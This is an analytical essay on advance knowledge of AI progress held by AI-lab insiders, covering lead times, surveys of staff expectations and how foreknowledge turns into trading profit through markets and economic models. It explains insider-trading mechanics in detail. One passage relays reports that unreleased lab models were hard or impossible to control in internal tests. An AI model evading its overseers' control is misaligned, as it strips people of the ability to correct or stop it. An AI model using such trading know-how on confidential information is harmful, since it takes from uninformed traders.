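# Advance knowledge of AI progress as a financial and political advantage for insiders at AI companies

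## What is advance knowledge of AI progress, and who has it?

Advance knowledge of AI progress is information about what AI systems can do, or will soon be able to do, that some people have before the public does. Most of these people work for, invest in or advise the few companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. New models can move share prices and change what lawmakers think they should regulate, so people who learn about a model early may be able to make money or gain political influence. It is harder to establish how large this advantage is and how often anyone has used it.

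Suppose an engineer at an AI company tests a model that nobody outside the company has seen. The engineer finds that it reviews commercial contracts about as well as the software that a large, publicly traded publisher rents to law firms. The company plans to release the model in a few weeks. The engineer could do nothing with this information, or could bet against the publisher's shares, tip off a friend, bet on the release date at a betting site, or keep stock in the AI company that they had planned to sell.

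The engineer in the example is invented, but publishers' shares have fallen in this way before. On Friday 30 January 2026, Anthropic announced eleven plugins for Claude Cowork, its AI assistant for office work, including one that reviewed contracts and sorted nondisclosure agreements. Goodman's *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse* puts the falls that followed at about 15% for Thomson Reuters, 14% for RELX, which owns LexisNexis, and nearly 20% for LegalZoom. Thomson Reuters fell the following Tuesday, when its Toronto shares were down more than 17%, according to Marchese's *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business*. Anyone who read Friday's announcement and understood what it meant for legal publishers could therefore have traded on Monday using only public information. An engineer like the one in the example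 would also have had the weeks before the announcement in which to trade.

### The vocabulary

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general AI models. An insider is anyone with confidential access to a lab's information, whether or not the lab employs them. Foreknowledge is knowledge of a coming AI capability, release or finding before it is public, and lead time is how long an insider knows something before the public does. Lead times vary considerably between pieces of information. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck guessed that overall, a job inside a lab is about as informative as being able to see two and a half months into the future.

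Much advance knowledge comes from internal deployment, which is a lab's use of its own unreleased models. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, from Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect the most advanced systems to appear inside the companies first, and some never to be released. Internal deployment gives more people advance knowledge, because staff who had no part in building a model may use it every day. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal use as upstream of public release, since labs use their best unreleased systems to speed up research on the next ones. The interviews in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) suggest that many researchers expect labs to become more secretive. Of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question, half thought labs would keep models capable of AI research to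 themselves, and only a fifth expected public release.

In securities law, material nonpublic information is unpublished information that a reasonable investor would consider important. CertFuel's *Material Nonpublic Information (MNPI)*, a study aid for finance exams, adds that information stays nonpublic until it has spread widely and the market has had time to absorb it. The engineer's discovery is nonpublic, and it is probably material to the publisher's shareholders, given what happened to Thomson Reuters. Whether trading on it would be illegal depends on other factors too, including whose trust the engineer would be breaking.

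### Events, capabilities and convictions

The engineer knows different kinds of things. The planned release is a dated event, meaning it will happen on a day the company has chosen or nearly chosen. The model's skill with contracts is a measured capability, as is a test score or an unpublished scientific result that a model has produced. The engineer may also have a general conviction about where AI is heading, such as the belief that AI will do most legal drafting within three years.

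An AI company can keep dated events and measured capabilities secret because they are facts about its own plans and computers, and it decides who sees them. It has commercial reasons to be careful, since a rival that learns a release date can launch a day earlier, and a rival that gets hold of the model can train a cheaper one on its answers, a practice called distillation. Both kinds of fact are also definite enough to bet on. Struct, a site that tracks prediction markets, lists a contract on the date of OpenAI's next major release, which counts an open beta as a release but not a closed one. DeFi Rate describes contracts on which AI model will top a public leaderboard on a set day. An employee who has seen a new model's scores has a good idea of which model will win, although another lab may release a better one just before that day.

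People who hold general convictions about AI progress usually share them publicly. Stix and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly predicting that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. In *What the AI Insiders Knew (and When They Knew It)*, Andrews, the head of a software firm, argues that the big labs knew years before ChatGPT that larger models trained on more data would keep getting better. But Andrews also says the proof was in published papers and company filings, so those insiders had taken a public argument seriously when most people had not.

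Buck gives two exceptions. People at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how best to divide computing power between a bigger model and more training data, before DeepMind published them. OpenAI staff also seem to have learned well before others that scaling up one method of training AI agents would not be enough for massive gains. An outsider might have held the same opinions, but with less reason to bet much on them.

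### The insiders

Anyone can hold a general conviction, so the table covers only the other two kinds of knowledge. It lists what each group could normally learn through its work. The entries are inferred from what the jobs require, and practice varies between labs.

| Group | Dated events | Measured capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | Often, for projects they work on | Often before anyone else |
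| Executives | Yes, since they set the dates | Yes, mostly in summary |
| Directors | Major launches | Summaries, especially of risks |
| Investors and bankers | Sometimes, around a funding round or share listing | Sometimes, through demonstrations |
| Cloud and chip partners | Roughly, from the capacity a lab books | Seldom, unless they also sell the model |
| Outside testers | Roughly, from the testing schedule | Yes, within the scope of their tests |
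| Briefed officials | Depends on the briefing | Mostly those that bear on security or safety |

Even the best-placed employees have only partial knowledge of AI progress. Labs divide sensitive work into compartments, and Buck estimates that a technical employee's knowledge is somewhat more than halfway between that of a well-connected outside researcher and that of the chief executive. Apart from gossip, employees also have to wait for other labs to announce their news. Some labs are more open with their staff than others. Anthropic's policy has been to restrict the few facts that need protection and share the rest, and Amodei gives the whole staff a long talk twice a month, according to Dong (董), in a 2026 article in Chinese on Anthropic's plans for employee share sales. Anthropic has several thousand employees, so this openness gives many people inside knowledge.

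People outside AI companies can also have advance knowledge of AI progress. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic, while preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, barred the bankers on the deal from working for OpenAI for six months. This restriction suggests that the bankers had access to useful information. Officials learn about progress through briefings and legally required reports. Buck mentions a California statute, SB 53, under which labs report every three months to the state's Office of Emergency Services on the risks of models they have deployed internally. Information can also leave a lab without its approval. In October 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the three had allegedly given the material to an outside AI safety organisation.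 The alleged sharing may have had nothing to do with money.

None of this is unique to AI. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices share trading, says it has brought insider trading cases against company directors and staff, their friends and relatives, employees of law firms, banks and printers, and government employees.

### What an insider can do with it

The most familiar use is trading, in which an insider buys or sells something whose price will move when the news comes out. An insider can also time the sale of their own shares in the lab, holding on before good news and selling before bad. This mattered less while the leading independent labs were private. But Anthropic went public in November 2026, ahead of OpenAI, as Palazzolo noted that day in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands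 of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, put the combined holdings of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees at a reported $232 billion. The lab can also time its announcements to suit a fundraising round or spoil a rival's launch, and its lobbyists can press for rules that fit products lawmakers have not heard of yet.

Insiders can also steer public debate, because having seen unreleased models gives them an authority that listeners cannot check. In late November 2026, for instance, 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI and Anthropic staff fear top AI models are too dangerous* (2026) relayed an Axios report that employees of both labs feared their most advanced internal models had become too powerful to release. The article treated this as a warning to investors in chips and data centres, though outsiders could not test whether the fear was justified.

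Short selling is a way to profit from a fall in a share's price. In an example from the SEC's *Investor Bulletin* on short selling, an investor borrows a share, sells it for $60, later buys one back for $40, returns it to the lender and keeps the $20 difference, less costs. If the price rises instead, the investor still has to buy a share to return, and there is no limit to the possible loss.

An option is the right to buy (a call) or sell (a put) a share at a fixed price until a set date. Because a put fixes the sale price, it gains value as the share price falls. The SEC's *An Introduction to Options* describes a $220 put that lets its buyer sell 100 shares at $70 each, bought when the share price is $72. Two weeks later the share price has fallen to $60 and the put is worth $1,020. If the share price had been $75 on the last day, the buyer would have lost the whole $220.

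A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. In an example from CME Group's *Start trading Prediction Markets*, a contract on US economic growth costs $0.45 and pays $1 if growth reaches the stated level. The buyer can lose at most the $0.45 plus fees. The price is also a forecast, since $0.45 implies that traders think the event has about a 45% chance of happening.

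These instruments suit different kinds of foreknowledge. In the put example, the $12 fall in a $72 share would earn a short seller about 17%, while the owner of the put makes $800 on an outlay of $220, more than three and a half times the stake. But the share has to fall before the put expires. Somebody who is only generally convinced that legal software is doomed cannot say whether that will happen by December, and may buy a series of puts that expire worthless despite being right. Somebody who knows the launch date has a much better idea of which put to buy, but still has to guess how investors will react, and insiders are not always good at that. Buck recalls that the public response to ChatGPT seems to have surprised even the people who built it.

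An insider who bets on a release date in a prediction market doesn't have to guess how investors will react, because the contract pays on the release itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Prediction Markets* (2026), a briefing for US lawmakers, points out that the risk of insider trading may be higher where the outcome is more likely to be decided in advance, and a product launch is a clear example. The sums are modest compared with the stock market. Bets on OpenAI's latest model reached nearly $10 million in December 2025, according to Drew's *When Will We Reach AGI*, and the single contract that Struct lists, for a release on 16 December, drew about $30,000 from 101 traders.

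An insider has profited from foreknowledge if they knew something others did not, acted on it, and gained because of it. Conduct that meets all three conditions may still be legal, since the law has further requirements. Any one of the conditions can also be missing or unproven while the others are present. Four accounts on the prediction market Polymarket made over $13,000 between them when OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, The Information reported. Their bets and winnings were public, but inside knowledge was only suspected. In another case, OpenAI dismissed an employee over prediction-market activity and said that the person had used confidential information, but it gave no details of the trades, according to the Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The employee's gain is therefore unknown. A researcher whose shares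 in a lab have made them rich certainly gained and certainly knew a great deal, but may have done nothing with that knowledge except continue to work there.

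## How far ahead of the public do insiders see?

In the few cases with known dates, insiders at AI companies knew about a model or a finding one to ten months before the public did. How much they knew also varied. An employee may be able to predict the result of a training run before it finishes but not know what a rival lab will release next week.

### Where foreknowledge comes from

A lab has to reserve chips and data-centre space well before it can train a new model, so the people who negotiate these contracts know roughly when a large training run could start and how large it could be. Outsiders hear about the biggest contracts but seldom learn how a lab divides its computing power between customers and its own research. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) recommends that labs disclose some form of this split,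 because a shift towards internal use can show how quickly a lab is automating its research. The paper acknowledges that the figure is commercially sensitive, since it could alert a competitor to a new training run long before the model's release.

Once a lab knows how much computing power it will use, it can estimate how good the model will be. It does this with a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's performance to the computing power spent on training it. In pretraining, the longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Its average error is called the loss, and a lower loss is better. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 used the formula

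L(C) = aC^b + c

where L is the loss, C is the computing power and c is a floor that no amount of computing power would get below. The exponent b is negative, so the loss falls as C grows. Engineers train several small models, find the values of a, b and c that fit the results, and then put in the value of C for the large model.

Suppose a lab trains three small models with 1, 10 and 100 units of computing power and gets losses of 3.00, 2.60 and 2.28. The first tenfold increase lowered the loss by 0.40 and the next by 0.32, which is four fifths as much. If the pattern holds, the next four tenfold increases will lower it by about 0.26, 0.20, 0.16 and 0.13. A model trained with a million units should therefore have a loss of about 1.52, and the lab can work this out before training it.

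OpenAI did much the same with GPT-4. Shortly after training began, its engineers closely predicted the model's final loss by fitting the formula to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. They also predicted how well GPT-4 would do on a set of programming problems, using models with at most a thousandth of its computing power.

But nobody can tell from a loss of 1.52 whether a model can review a contract. Some abilities also don't follow the trend. The GPT-4 report described a test in which a model judges whether a bet was sensible, whatever its outcome. Earlier models had done worse at this as they got larger, so anyone extrapolating from them would have expected GPT-4 to do badly, but it did well.

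Researchers save copies of a model during training and run them on coding problems, exam questions and other standard tests, so they see scores weeks or months before the final version exists. Staff then start using the model in their own work. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that Claude Mythos, a model it held back from release, was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". Anthropic reported that staff who used a preview of the model were on average four times as productive.

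The disclosures that Charnock and colleagues propose are a good guide to what outsiders usually can't see. They include how an internal model scores on tests of AI research skill, whether it is much better than the public models at something like hacking, how long it works without human direction, and how many employees can use it. An employee with access can answer several of these questions by trying the model. Anthropic acknowledged this advantage when it announced the Anthropic Institute, which studies AI's effects on society. It wrote that the institute "has access to information that only the builders of frontier AI systems possess", and promised to report candidly on what it learned.

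Executives usually settle the release date last, when there may be only weeks or days left before the public finds out. Insiders' advance knowledge therefore tends to become more precise as the time left to use it runs out. A scaling law gives them a vague picture many months ahead, while a launch plan gives them an exact one shortly before the release.

### How long the lead lasts

The first three rows of the table come from Buck. The last two come from research that Anthropic published in October 2026, described at the end of this section.

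| What insiders knew | Known inside the lab | Public | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Pretraining finished around August 2022 | Released March 2023 | About 7 months |
| The reasoning work behind OpenAI's o1 | By November 2023 | o1 released September 2024 | At least 10 months |
| Claude Mythos's test results | First internal deployment, 2026 | Results published, 2026 | About 1 month |
| Anthropic staff's expectations of AI | Poll closed 12 August 2026 | 16 October 2026 | About 2 months |
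| Hours worked by AI agents at Anthropic | August 2026 | 16 October 2026 | 6 to 11 weeks |

The first three rows measure different intervals, so they don't show that lead times have collapsed. The GPT-4 figure runs from the end of pretraining to release. The Mythos figure runs from the first internal use to the publication of test results, and would be longer if it started at the end of pretraining. The o1 figure is the least certain, because news reports in November 2023 had mentioned an OpenAI project called Q*, so outsiders knew that something existed but not how well it worked.

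The table also leaves out every model that is still secret, because a lead time can't be measured until the lab publishes something. The longest leads may therefore be missing.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, reached his broader estimate of two and a half months by imagining a choice between a job at a frontier lab, with all the private information that comes with it, and a crystal ball that shows him everything he would know some number of months from now. The estimate is how far ahead the crystal ball would have to see before he had no preference. He says he isn't very sure of this judgment, that it is close to the median view of the lab staff he has asked, and that he would like someone to do a proper survey.

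He was also asking which information would help him make AI go well, not which would make money. The private information he values most is about how labs train their models to behave safely and how trustworthy the people in charge are, which would be of little use to someone betting against a software company. He ranks knowledge of capabilities lower, and doubts that staff now get it much sooner than outsiders do, because labs tend to release models soon after testing them.

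For a trader, then, two and a half months could be too high. It could also be too low, because Buck is comparing lab staff with himself, and he talks to lab researchers all the time and hears the rumours. Most investors and lawmakers hear less, and later. A trader may not need months anyway, since two days' notice of a launch is enough time to buy an option. I would therefore treat the estimate as a rough guide to how much more lab staff know than well-informed outside researchers, not as a measure of how much they could earn.

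### What employees do not see

Secrecy inside the labs limits what any one employee knows. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) recalls joining in late 2022, when about forty people worked on two floors. He now describes the company as a massive organisation "with many silos and secrets", though he left in 2023 and says he has very little idea what happens there now. His description doesn't quite contradict the accounts of Anthropic's openness with its staff, because a company can discuss its strategy freely while keeping a training method within one team.

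Employees know even less about other labs, and they can be wrong about what their rivals know. Buck has heard that OpenAI kept quiet about how it trained models to reason step by step, but wrongly assumed that the other companies had already worked it out. If so, OpenAI's staff had valuable information but could hardly have judged its worth, because they didn't realise it was still secret.

Insiders can also fail to foresee progress at other labs. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, released its V3 model in December 2024, and Buck says it was much better than most people expected, including employees of American AI companies. Two years earlier, the reaction to ChatGPT had surprised its own makers.

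### Is the lead growing?

Buck expects insiders' lead over the public to shrink in the near term, because competition pushes labs to release their models quickly. He doubts that OpenAI could still hold back a leading model for seven months. But he thinks insiders' lead could grow again if one lab pulled well ahead of the others, for instance because its AI systems were speeding up its research. A lab confident of its position would have less reason to release its best model and could keep it for internal work.

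Some reporting from late 2026 suggests the gap has already widened, though for a different reason. Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies for the Axios report mentioned earlier, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They said that both labs had models far more powerful than any they had released, that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers, and that the models had been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some employees wanted to keep future models for internal use only, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

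OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and pointed out that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security.

The sources are anonymous, and two dozen people are a small part of the two companies' staff. They may also be unusually worried, since worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter. But they had little to gain financially from saying this, because a lab that stops releasing models will probably earn less. There is also some public evidence for the claim about capabilities. Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. The unreleased models are therefore probably much better, at least in some fields. It is much harder to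 say how many months ahead they are. If the labs do keep their best models to themselves, insiders' lead on those models could last indefinitely.

Even a lead that stays the same length becomes more valuable when progress speeds up. Suppose the best public model can reliably finish tasks that take a person eight hours, and that this length doubles at a steady rate. An insider with a lead of two and a half months has seen a model that can handle tasks longer by a factor of

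2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

If the length doubles every six months, the factor is 2^(2.5/6), or about 1.3, and the insider has seen a model that can do just under eleven hours of work. Few people would change their plans because of that difference. If the length doubles every two months, the factor is about 2.4 and the unreleased model can do 19 hours of work. If it doubles every month, the factor is about 5.7 and the model can do 45 hours, more than a full working week. At that speed, an insider would need a lead of only about 13 days to have the advantage that two and a half months gave at the slowest rate. Even if labs released their models much faster than they do now, their staff might still be further ahead of the public.

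These doubling times are only illustrations, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the rate of improvement is accelerating. It also reports from internal data that Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025, though more code doesn't necessarily mean proportionally faster progress.

### Why lab staff expect more than the public

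In August 2026, Anthropic asked its staff and the American public mostly the same questions about the future of AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that the two groups had very different expectations. Some figures in the table come from a Korean summary of the full report, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park [박정환], 2026).

| Question | US public | Anthropic staff |
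|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| Think AI could handle four fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | 5% | Over half |
| Say AI cuts a task to a quarter of the time or less | 26% | 59% |
| US economic growth in 2030 implied by the median person's answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

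Only people with jobs were asked about their own work, and the public's figure for time saved covers only those who use AI at work. For the growth figures in the last row, the researchers entered each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model, so the figures depend on that model as well as on what people believe.

The two samples also differed. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel and weighted the answers to match the population. The 1,334 employees, about a quarter of Anthropic's staff, answered an unweighted internal poll. According to Park, the public could answer "don't know", and between 12% and 21% did so, depending on the question. The researchers left those people out. Counting them lowers the share of adults who expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 from 39% to between 31% and 34%. The employees could skip a question but had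 no "don't know" option. These differences don't come close to explaining a gap of 52 percentage points.

Employees may disagree with the public because they have seen unreleased models, but a few months' foreknowledge seems too little to explain such a large disagreement about 2030, unless what they saw changed their view of the whole trend. If secret models were the main reason, I would also expect employees to rate today's AI more highly than the public does, but the two groups largely agreed about what AI can do now. That agreement isn't conclusive, because the employees may have been thinking only of released models when they answered.

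Everyday experience probably matters more. Park reports that the researchers attribute the gap to the groups' different experience of AI rather than to different theories of the labour market. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive AI agents at the company worked six times as many hours as employees did. Someone who directs agents all day can easily imagine them doing most of the job. But outsiders can buy similar tools, so much of this experience isn't secret. It also comes from a company with many programmers, whose work current AI is unusually good at. Nurses who expect AI to do little of their work by 2030 and engineers who expect it to do most of theirs could both be right.

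Selection is another explanation, and I find it hard to dismiss. People who expect little from AI are unlikely to apply to Anthropic. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company that grew out of the fear that AI could end humanity. Its staff now include true believers, effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do the most good it can) and people hoping to get rich from the share listing. Anthropic's chief executive has worried about the last group, according to *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question in job interviews* (Mills, 2026). These people have very different motives, but most of them probably expect AI to become very powerful.

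Optimism could play a part too. Employees own stock in their company and work hard on its products, and both give them reasons to believe the products will be extraordinary. But Sacher and colleagues found that, among both staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. If staff are biased, they seem to be biased towards thinking AI will be powerful rather than towards thinking everything will turn out well.

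Experts outside the labs also disagree with the public. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* found the two groups far apart in their enthusiasm and predictions. Pew surveyed the public in August 2024, two years before Anthropic did. The surveys asked different questions, so we can't compare the sizes of the gaps. But Pew's result suggests that such a gap can appear without access to one lab's secrets. I suspect that selection and daily experience explain most of the difference at Anthropic, and secret information only a little.

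It would be easier to judge how far ahead insiders see if lab staff had a forecasting record. A fair test would put the same dated questions to employees and well-informed outsiders, ask for probabilities, and score both groups once the answers were known. I know of no published test like this. Anthropic's survey isn't a substitute, because 91% is the share of staff who expect a discovery by 2030, not the probability they give it. The other evidence is scattered and mixed. OpenAI's engineers predicted GPT-4's loss very accurately, which shows that insiders can forecast a narrow technical quantity in their own lab. But insiders did no better than anyone else at anticipating the public reaction to ChatGPT or the competition from DeepSeek.

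The public's view may be moving towards the staff's. Park notes that when Morning Consult repeated the survey in late September, the share of adults who expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%. By late November, Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, but a proof of that importance supports the view of the 91%. Some of them, however, may already have been using the unreleased model that found it, or an earlier version, when they answered in August, so the proof doesn't show that they are better forecasters.

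## How does early knowledge turn into trading profit?

An employee who learns about a new model early doesn't own the model and may see little of its revenue. They can still profit, because a new technology changes the prices of things that anyone can buy or sell. In *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971), the economist Jack Hirshleifer illustrated this with Eli Whitney, who patented the cotton gin in 1794 and spent years trying, mostly without success, to make people pay to use it.

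Hirshleifer pointed out that Whitney, as the first person to know about the cotton gin, could also have tried to get rich by trading before the news spread, though apparently he didn't. The gin was likely to affect the prices of cotton, cotton land and enslaved people, as well as the prospects of warehouse and shipping firms and the rival wool trade. Hirshleifer called such price changes the pecuniary effects of an invention. They move wealth from some people to others, whereas the technological effects increase what people can produce.

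A small technical advance can have a large effect on prices. Hirshleifer noted that a slightly better locomotive might lead planners to send a railway along a different route, with drastic effects on the price of land. Similarly, Anthropic billed its Claude Cowork plugins of January 2026 as a relatively minor product update, Fortune (2026) reported, and a global sell-off followed.

### Foreknowledge and discovery

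Hirshleifer distinguished foreknowledge from discovery. Foreknowledge is knowing early what everyone will later learn, such as tomorrow's weather. Discovery is finding out something that would stay unknown unless someone investigated it, such as whether an alloy with an extremely high melting point is possible. A lab makes a discovery when it finds that a training method works. Once the lab has decided to release the resulting model, its staff have foreknowledge, because the public will find out on launch day.

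To show what foreknowledge is worth, Hirshleifer imagined a community where everyone has 100 units of corn now. Next year each person will have 200 units in a good year or 80 in a bad one, and everyone thinks the chance of a good year is 60%. People can trade claims on next year's corn. A claim that pays one unit in a good year sells for 0.3 units of today's corn, and a claim that pays one unit in a bad year sells for 0.5. Each person's wealth is therefore 100 + (200 × 0.3) + (80 × 0.5), or 200 units of today's corn.

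Suppose one person secretly learns that the year will be good. They can exchange everything they own for about 667 good-year claims at the old price. When the news comes out, the price of a claim rises to 0.5, and the person's wealth is 333 units. If everyone had heard the news at once, the price would have jumped before anyone could trade, and they would all have ended up with the corn they started with. The early knowledge produced no extra corn, so the insider's gain came from the neighbours who sold their claims at the old price.

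In an economy with production, public information has social value because people can use it to change what they invest in. Information doesn't redirect anyone else's investment while it stays secret. But Hirshleifer noticed that a person who has already traded on it has a strong reason to spread the news, since the price won't move until others hear it.

He also thought several things would limit an inventor's profits. The inventor might have little money to bet with. Selling the information would be hard, because anyone can claim to have a valuable secret. He thought the most important limit was that markets for very specific claims mostly don't exist. Whitney would have had to trade cotton itself, and so many other things affected its price that he couldn't even be sure the gin would lower it.

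Prediction markets now supply some of the missing claims that pay out on a specific event. A contract on a model's release date is very close to one of the corn claims in Hirshleifer's model. An engineer who wants to bet against a software company's shares is still in Eli Whitney's position, because the share price also depends on things the engineer has no advance knowledge of.

### How much should an insider trade?

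A large seller pushes the price down, which reduces the profit on every share sold. Hirshleifer assumed that one person's trades would hardly affect prices. *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) worked out how much an insider should trade when their trades do move the price.

Kyle's model has one insider, who knows what a share will be worth once the news is out. It also has uninformed traders, who buy and sell at random, and market makers, who set the price and take the other side of every order. The market makers see only the total of all orders, so they can't tell which came from the insider. Competition forces them to set the price at their best estimate of the share's value given that total, so they break even on average.

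Let v be the share's true value, p₀ its price before trading, x the number of shares the insider buys (negative if they sell) and u the net number that the uninformed traders buy. The market makers set the price

p = p₀ + λ(x + u)

where λ is how far the price moves for each share of net orders. The insider doesn't know u in advance, but it averages zero, so the profit they expect is

(v − p₀ − λx)x

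The insider's profit is largest when they trade x = (v − p₀)/(2λ) shares, where v is the true value of a share, p₀ is the starting price, and λ is the amount each share traded moves the price. This trade pushes the price halfway from p₀ to v. Beyond that point, the worse price on all their shares costs them more than they gain by trading another one.

The remaining unknown is λ. It depends on how uncertain the share's value is and on how much uninformed trading there is. Call the standard deviations of these two quantities s_v and s_u. If the insider trades β shares for every dollar of mispricing, the market makers' best estimate of the value requires λ = βs_v²/(β²s_v² + s_u²). The insider's own calculation requires β = 1/2λ. Solving the two equations together gives

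λ = s_v / 2s_u

x = (s_u / s_v)(v − p₀)

average profit = s_v × s_u / 2

Suppose s_v is $5 and s_u is a million shares. Each million shares of net orders then moves the price by $2.50, and the insider's average profit across all the news they might receive is $2.5 million. If they learn that the share is worth $10 less than its price, they sell two million shares. This pushes the price down by about $5, so they sell at about $5 above the true value and gain about $10 million. If the share were worth only $5 less, they would sell one million shares and gain $2.5 million. Profit rises with the square of the mispricing, so one big surprise is worth more than several ordinary ones.

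All of this money comes from the uninformed traders, because the market makers break even. If uninformed trading doubles, the insider can trade twice as much without moving the price any further, and earns twice as much. The insider's profit therefore depends as much on the size of the market as on the quality of the secret. In a small prediction market, such as the $30,000 contract on an OpenAI release date, even someone who was certain of the date could win no more than the other traders were willing to bet.

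### Why the insider trades slowly

Kyle also considered a market with many rounds of trading, rather than the single round described above, and found that the insider would spread their orders over them. Selling two million shares at once would lower the price received for all of them, so the insider sells a small parcel near the original price, then another at a slightly lower price, and so on. At any moment their orders are a small part of the total, but they all push the price in the same direction.

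When trading is continuous, the insider's average profit is exactly double that from a single round, or $5 million in the example. The price reaches the true value just as trading ends, whereas with a single round only half of the insider's information gets into the price.

The model also gives a rough estimate of what a longer lead time is worth. If uninformed trading is independent from day to day, s_u grows with the square root of the number of days, so an insider with 50 trading days before the news comes out would earn about five times as much as one with two. The extra time helps even if the insider learns nothing more, because there are more uninformed orders to hide among.

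### Where the model fits AI labs badly

Kyle's model has a single insider, but hundreds of people at a lab may know about a coming launch. If two of them want to sell the same stock, each has a reason to sell before the other. The price then falls sooner, and they make less profit in total.

The insider in the model also knows exactly what the share is worth, whereas a lab engineer knows only what the AI can do. Suppose the engineer sells two million shares, believing they are overpriced by $10, and the news turns out not to matter. The sale pushes the price down by about $5, and when the price recovers, the engineer has lost about $10 million. Someone who is right about investors' reactions only half the time would make nothing on average.

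Few engineers could place such a bet, because two million shares at $100 each cost $200 million. Options would let an employee take a larger position with less money, but the employee could easily lose all of it. Unlike a real employee, the insider in Kyle's model can trade any amount, doesn't mind risk, and doesn't face dismissal or prosecution.

Kyle's insider also differs from lab staff in timing. The insider receives one piece of information about a fixed value and knows when trading will end, whereas lab staff see new test results every week and launch dates slip. *Insider Trading with Stochastic Valuation* studies an insider closer to their position, who keeps receiving signals about a changing value until a public announcement at an unpredictable time. In that model, later signals are as informative as earlier ones but add little to the insider's advantage.

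*Kyle Meets Friedman* models an insider who receives a new signal each period and has to decide how much of it to use now and how much to save, as a household does with its income. At an AI lab, a leak or a rival's launch could make saved information worthless overnight, so an insider there probably has more reason to trade quickly than the one in Kyle's original model.

### Why prices don't already contain the news

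Professional investors have a strong incentive to find out what labs are about to release, and their trading should move prices in advance. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) explains why prices cannot reveal everything these investors learn.

"On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets" models a market in which anyone can pay a fixed cost to learn part of what determines an asset's return. People who pay buy when the news is good, which raises the price, and people who haven't paid try to infer the news from the price. If the price revealed the news perfectly, nobody would pay, because they could get the information free. But if nobody paid, the price would contain no information, and it would be worth paying again. A stable outcome therefore requires something else that also moves the price. In the model, this is random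 variation in the asset's supply, so a high price could mean either good news or a shortage.

People pay for information until the benefit of having it equals the cost. When information is cheaper or better, prices reflect more of it, but never all of it. For AI companies, the people paying are analysts who test new models, track data centre construction and interview customers. Lab employees learn much more through their jobs, at no extra cost. Their advantage is the information that analysts found too expensive or impossible to discover. If this argument is right, some such gap will usually exist, but its size has to be estimated from data.

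### How far AI news moves prices

The best-known share-price fall came after DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download, on 20 January 2025. Nvidia, which makes the chips that most labs use, lost 17.0% of its value between the market closes on Friday 24 January and Monday 27 January, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026). R1 was about as good as OpenAI's o1 at mathematics and science, but DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens (pieces of text), while OpenAI charged $15 for o1-preview. DeepSeek also reported very low training costs. Investors concluded that the industry might need far fewer chips than they had assumed.

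In July 2026 another Chinese lab, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3, which was also close to the best models then available, but this time the worst price falls were elsewhere.

| Share or index | DeepSeek R1 (24–27 January 2025) | Kimi K3 (15–17 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| SOX index of chip companies | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
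| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | n/a | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | n/a | −35.1% |

Taboga's explanation is that Moonshot priced Kimi K3 like a leading model, so investors learned nothing new from its release about how many chips the industry would need. But the model added a competitor for MiniMax and Zhipu, two Chinese labs with no other large business. A Moonshot insider who expected a repeat of the DeepSeek selloff and bet against Nvidia would have gained less than 5%, while a bet against Zhipu would have gained 35%.

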